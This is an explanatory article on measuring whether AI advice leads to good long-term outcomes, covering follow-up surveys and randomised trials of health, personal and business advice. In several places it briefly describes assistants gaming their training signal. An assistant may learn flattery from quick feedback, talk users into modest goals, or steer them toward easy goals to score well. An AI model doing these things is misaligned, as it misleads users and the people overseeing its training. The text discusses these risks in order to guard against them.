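One way to build the family of policies is to train a single policy on quick feedback and then adjust it, for example by pushing suspected clickbait down the ranking to different degrees. The other is to train each policy on a different mixture of rewards. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of one policy trained on 0.8 × clicks + 0.2 × likes and another on 0.4 × clicks + 0.6 × likes. A second, slower policy then learns which policy in the family leads to the best long-term outcome for each kind of user.

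The saving comes from having less to learn at the slow level. Rastogi and colleagues start from a bound on the error in estimating a policy's long-term value, which grows with

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of long-term outcomes, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and K is the KL divergence between the starting point and the best long-term policy. Quick feedback moves the starting point closer to that policy, which lowers K, so the company needs fewer outcomes. In a numerical example, a policy has 50 parameters, and quick feedback sets 49 correctly, so long-term data is needed only for the last one. This cuts the number of long-term outcomes needed by 98%, or by 88% if the quick feedback is counted too. The example assumes that short-term and long-term goals almost entirely match. If quick feedback teaches an assistant to flatter, many more than one parameter may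 need correcting.

The method did well in three main experiments, but simulations supplied the long-term feedback in all of them. In the experiment closest to advice, a language model played a child or an expert who talked to an assistant for five turns. The slow policy chose how to weight helpfulness against harmlessness, and another language model judged the whole conversation. Choosing the weights by persona worked better than using one setting for everyone. The recommender experiment used real user data from Kuaishou, but the researchers wrote the formula for whether users came back. They list the lack of public data with real feedback at several timescales as a limitation.

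Suppose a company combines the approaches in this section by training five versions of an assistant with different mixtures of simulated hindsight, accuracy checks and user ratings. It assigns them at random to people with questions about health, work, money or relationships, and later finds out how things went for 5,000 of them. That gives about 250 outcomes for each version in each subject. If half of the outcomes are good, the difference between two versions within a subject has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the company could reliably detect only differences of about 12.5 points or more.

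That is far too little data to train a language model, but it may be enough to show that the version people rate highest gives the worst health advice. But the company can use the outcomes only to choose among the versions it has built. If all five were trained on a simulator that overestimates how easily people find new jobs, even the best of them may give bad career advice.

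## Following up people who took the advice

A podcast app records every later listen, but an assistant's logs usually end when the person closes the chat and don't include how the job search, diet or apology turned out. To build a long-term value model for advice, a company has to ask people what happened, and how it asks determines what the model can learn.

The outcome should be something the person cares about. Before the assistant gives any advice, the company could ask what the person hopes will be different in three months, and later ask how close they came. If the company asked about those hopes after the advice, an assistant could score well by talking people into modest ones.

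Users need to be asked for consent to a follow-up before they read the system's answer. People who have just read a pleasing answer are more likely to agree, so asking afterwards would over-represent satisfied users, especially for a version of the system that flatters them.

The company then assigns each person at random to one version of the assistant and keeps them on it, because if someone gets advice from three versions in a month, nobody can tell which one helped. The company contacts people whether or not they still use the product. It also keeps a holdout group on the old version for a year or more, since a career change may look bad after three months and good after twelve.

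The company can use these records to fit a model that predicts the later result from a person's circumstances, decision and early reports. The model relies on the same assumptions as any surrogate index, so it can fail if advice affects people in ways that the early reports don't capture. A few trials have compared early reports with later results.

### Personal advice and well-being

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025, 2,302 people, broadly representative of British adults, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants in eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while those in a ninth chatted about hobbies. The eight groups' chatbots differed in their safety instructions, how concrete their advice was, and whether they had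 personal information about the user. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

In the eight advice groups, 75% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 60% of that group said they had followed them. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had acted on its advice.

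The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group. At the second survey they scored 0.02 points lower (95% interval −0.07 to +0.04). Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation near 1, so any lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies was probably very small.

A company would have wrongly expected the advice groups to do better if it tracked uptake, or worse if it tracked immediate mood. Asking people later was more accurate. When the second survey asked whether the advice had made them feel better, the advice and hobby groups gave about the same answers, which agrees with the well-being scores.

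The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether advice is better than nothing. It also tested a single conversation, mostly about fairly mild problems. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about judging advice as soon as people read it. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports that leading models outperformed crowdsourced human advice on single questions about well-being, but good answers don't guarantee that people will be better off weeks later.

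### Why followers look better off

In the British trial, following advice on a personal problem had no special advantage. Among people who received personal advice, the well-being of those who followed it rose by 0.11 points more than that of those who didn't, but in the hobby group the gap was 0.17 points. Without the hobby group for comparison, the 0.11-point gap could have made the trial look like a success.

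Suppose half the users are ready to change something in their lives. Their well-being will rise by 0.3 points whatever the assistant tells them, and 90% of them follow its advice. The other half won't improve, and 60% of them follow the advice.

average gain of followers = 0.45 × 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.18

average gain of non-followers = 0.05 × 0.3 / 0.25 = 0.06

People who followed the advice gain 0.12 points more than those who didn't, even though the advice had no effect. Adjusting for age or income wouldn't remove the gap, because it comes from a difference in readiness, which the company doesn't record.

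Random assignment solves this if the company compares everyone who got version A with everyone who got version B, including those who ignored the advice. The share of people who are ready to change then differs between the two groups only by chance.

The trial supports giving the chatbot personal information, but it doesn't give a value for following advice that a company could safely put into a reward. Personal information raised the share of people who followed the chatbot's advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised well-being at the second survey by 0.05 points. If the whole gain in well-being came from the extra followers, each of them would have gained 0.05 / 0.041, or about 1.2 points. That isn't plausible, because it is more than ten times the gap between followers and non-followers. Personal information probably helped in other ways, for instance by making the advice fit better.

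### A second opinion in the clinic

Medical studies can measure more objective outcomes than questionnaire answers. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark comes with advice, and a red mark comes with a warning that the clinician must read before continuing.

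*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. The team came from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County. Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Every clinician who had used it and answered the survey said it improved the care they gave. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that chance could explain.

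In a later randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| Measure | Result with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Experts judge the diagnosis appropriate | Odds 74% higher |
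| Experts judge the treatment plan appropriate | Odds 71% higher |
| Patients report high satisfaction | Odds 2% higher, not significant |
| Treatment fails within 14 days | Odds 23% lower, not significant |

The raw failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. The 23% reduction appears only after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, and its 95% interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment matters because the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics.

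Expert ratings would have predicted a clear benefit and patient satisfaction none, but the trial was too small to show which prediction was right. Detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the trial had. The number needed is higher still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

There is reason to discount the expert ratings here, because the experts judge the same notes that the tool reads and prompts clinicians to improve. Better notes may reflect better care, or clinicians may only be documenting the same care more fully.

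*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers examined a patient, wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients.

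The physicians who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that figure by only about one percentage point. For 59 of the patients, academic doctors who hadn't seen them also rated the plans from the written notes. The academics found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans, while the physicians who had seen those patients found no clear difference. Laboratory tests gave little support to the academics' ratings. The model's comments led health workers to order more tests for anaemia and urinary infections, but those tests didn't find significantly more cases.

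The academics may still have been right about some patients. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, where the academics expected more benefit from extra treatment than the physicians did. Years of follow-up could show who was right, but the study had none, because for ethical reasons the physicians treated everyone and the health workers' plans were never carried out. A company that uses experts to judge an assistant's advice should at least give them facts that the assistant and the user didn't supply.

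### Business advice with opposite effects

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half got an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. The others got a training guide, which hardly any of them mentioned using. The researchers measured revenue and profit three times before the trial and four times over the two months after it began, and 97% of the owners completed every later survey.

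The average effect was close to zero. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done more than 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because revenue varies so much among successful businesses.

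This did not show up in how owners used the adviser. 88% of the owners of weaker businesses asked at least one question, compared with 84% of the owners of stronger ones. They asked about similar things and received similar suggestions. It did not show up in the owners' opinions either. Otis and colleagues asked both groups about the quality and relevance of the business advice they were getting from all sources, and found that the adviser had no consistent effect on the answers.

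The results differed because owners acted on different suggestions. Owners of weaker businesses turned more often to price cuts and advertising. In surveys, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned at least one of these, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Owners of stronger businesses picked ideas that suited their situation, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Two months may be too short to judge a price cut that wins customers slowly, but the results give no sign that these cuts were about to help.

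A predictor of business outcomes would need data on how the business was doing beforehand and what the owner did. From the conversation alone, it would give the same forecast for an owner about to follow a suggestion to make a ruinous price cut and one about to ignore it. With the extra information, a company could also test different advice for different owners. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, suggests tighter guardrails for weaker performers and giving the adviser more facts about each business.

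### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its assistant improves well-being by 0.05 standard deviations more than the old one. That is a small effect, but one conversation is a small part of anyone's life. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people.

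This assumes that everyone follows the advice. If only a fifth do, and the rest gain nothing, the average effect falls by a factor of five, to 0.01. The number of people required grows with the square of that factor, so it is 25 times as large. If only a tenth of people then answer the follow-up, the company has to invite ten times that number.

| Situation | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Everyone follows the advice and answers | 6,300 |
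| Three quarters follow, everyone answers | 11,200 |
| A fifth follow, everyone answers | 157,000 |
| A fifth follow, a tenth answer | 1.6 million invited |

The second row uses roughly the rate at which people in the British trial reported following advice. Paid volunteers who know that researchers will question them may follow advice more often than ordinary users, or say that they do.

In the last row, a single comparison between two versions requires more than three million invitations. The largest AI companies have enough users for that, but sending more invitations doesn't correct the bias from who chooses to answer. Suppose half the people do well under both versions. With version A, 10% of people answer, whether or not they did well. Version B has a warmer manner, and 12% of those who did well answer but only 8% of those who did badly. Both versions have a response rate of 10%, but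 version B appears to have a success rate of 60%, compared with 50% for version A.

Following fewer people more carefully is usually better. Luettgau and colleagues paid participants £18 an hour for the second survey to keep them in the trial. At a 95% response rate, getting the 157,000 answers in each group would require about 165,000 invitations per group. A 15-minute survey of both groups would cost about £1.4 million at the same rate of pay. Keeping people for longer is harder. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial with 486 students, about 80% completed the week 2 survey and between 70% and 74% completed the week 6 survey.

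Asking people the same questions before they get the advice also reduces the sample needed. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required sample by about half. Finding out who benefits requires more people. Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of the users takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

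### Harms to a few people

A podcast that someone dislikes wastes an evening, but bad advice can end their marriage or lead to their death. An average can hide such harm almost completely. Suppose a new version causes a severe crisis in one extra person per 1,000, and each crisis lowers that person's well-being by 2 standard deviations. The average falls by 0.002 standard deviations, and detecting that drop would take about 3.9 million people in each group.

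Counting the crises directly requires far fewer people. About 23,500 people in each group are enough to detect a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. For a rarer harm that rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, each group needs about 2.4 million.

The trials so far were much smaller. Luettgau and colleagues found that about 6% to 8% of people in every group moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety. At Penda, reviewers examined all 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the randomised trial and attributed none to the tool. However, Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

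Rare benefits also don't show up in an overall failure rate. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician credits AI Consult with alerting her to a child's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. One such case matters enormously to the family but doesn't noticeably change a failure rate of 2%.

A person in crisis is also unlikely to fill in a survey, so a company needs other ways to learn of serious harm, such as reports from relatives and doctors, and staff to investigate those reports. It can't use a trial to find out how dangerous an unsafe version is, because the trial would expose people to the danger. In the British trial, a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one. Using the filter was right, but it means the trial's result doesn't apply to a chatbot without one.

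Even a careful trial can hurt some participants, as the Kenyan one apparently did. Otis and colleagues defend it by saying that nobody knew beforehand whether the adviser would help, and that owners gave informed consent and could stop using it at any time. This seems fair for a trial of a few hundred people. A company with millions of users has a stronger duty to look for such harm early and to stop when it finds it. To do that, it has to decide before the trial which groups to check.

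### People who never agreed to take part

Business advice, like advice about a quarrel, affects people other than the user. Suppose the adviser helps a café earn an extra 10,000 shillings a month, of which 8,000 comes from the café across the road. A follow-up of users would record a gain of 10,000, though the two cafés together earn only 2,000 more. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that competitors outside their sample may have gained or lost. A company could measure such effects by assigning whole towns to different versions of the adviser and comparing the total revenue of each town's cafés.

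That doesn't work for a marriage. The company could ask users how their partner is doing, but the advice may have changed how they see their partner. Asking the partner would be more informative, but it would reveal that the user had discussed the marriage with a chatbot, and the partner never agreed to take part. Training an assistant only on users' own outcomes doesn't reward it for protecting people like the partner, so the company has to protect them through separate rules.

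AI advice can affect people who had nothing to do with the original problem. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They found that seeking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to ask other people for advice. That might help or harm their friends, and asking users whether their problem went away wouldn't reveal it.

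Follow-up also makes privacy harder to protect, because the company has to keep a link between a person and a sensitive conversation for months. Even a friendly message can do harm. If someone asked for help with leaving a violent husband, he might see a notification on their phone asking how it went. People should therefore be able to choose whether and how the company contacts them, and to withdraw later. Akbulut and colleagues explained the purpose of their study to participants afterwards and let them ask for their data to be permanently deleted.

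A company can also keep only what it needs to fit the predictor (the version, some facts about the person's situation, what they decided and how it turned out) and delete the rest of the conversation. But a rare illness combined with a job title may identify someone, and removing such details makes the predictor worse for people with unusual problems.

### Goals that are easy to measure

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing outcomes for medical trials. Some outcomes are easy to attribute to the model, while others, such as death rates, matter more but have many other causes. The same trade-off applies to an adviser that learns from outcomes, with the added risk that the adviser changes what people pursue.

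Suppose a company trains its assistant to improve people's pay and their satisfaction with life, and gives the two equal weight. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The predictor explains half the variation in pay but only 2% of the variation in satisfaction, because satisfaction depends on so much that the company doesn't know. The spread of the predictions is then

pay: √0.5 ≈ 0.71

satisfaction: √0.02 ≈ 0.14.

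Predicted pay varies five times as much as predicted satisfaction, so it determines most of the recommendations. The assistant will tend to tell people to take the better-paid job, although the company never decided that pay matters more. The small variation in predicted satisfaction is correct, because forecasts based on little information should stay close to the average. Giving satisfaction more weight would mostly amplify noise.

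Letting people name their own goals reduces this problem, because someone who wants more time with their children won't have their outcome scored by salary. It also makes outcomes harder to compare. "Mostly achieved" means something different for a person who hopes to sleep better than for one who hopes to save a marriage. If the company treats those answers as equal, the assistant scores best by steering conversations toward easier goals like sleep. Comparing versions of the assistant only among people who named similar goals before getting advice removes that incentive, but it splits already scarce outcome data into smaller groups.
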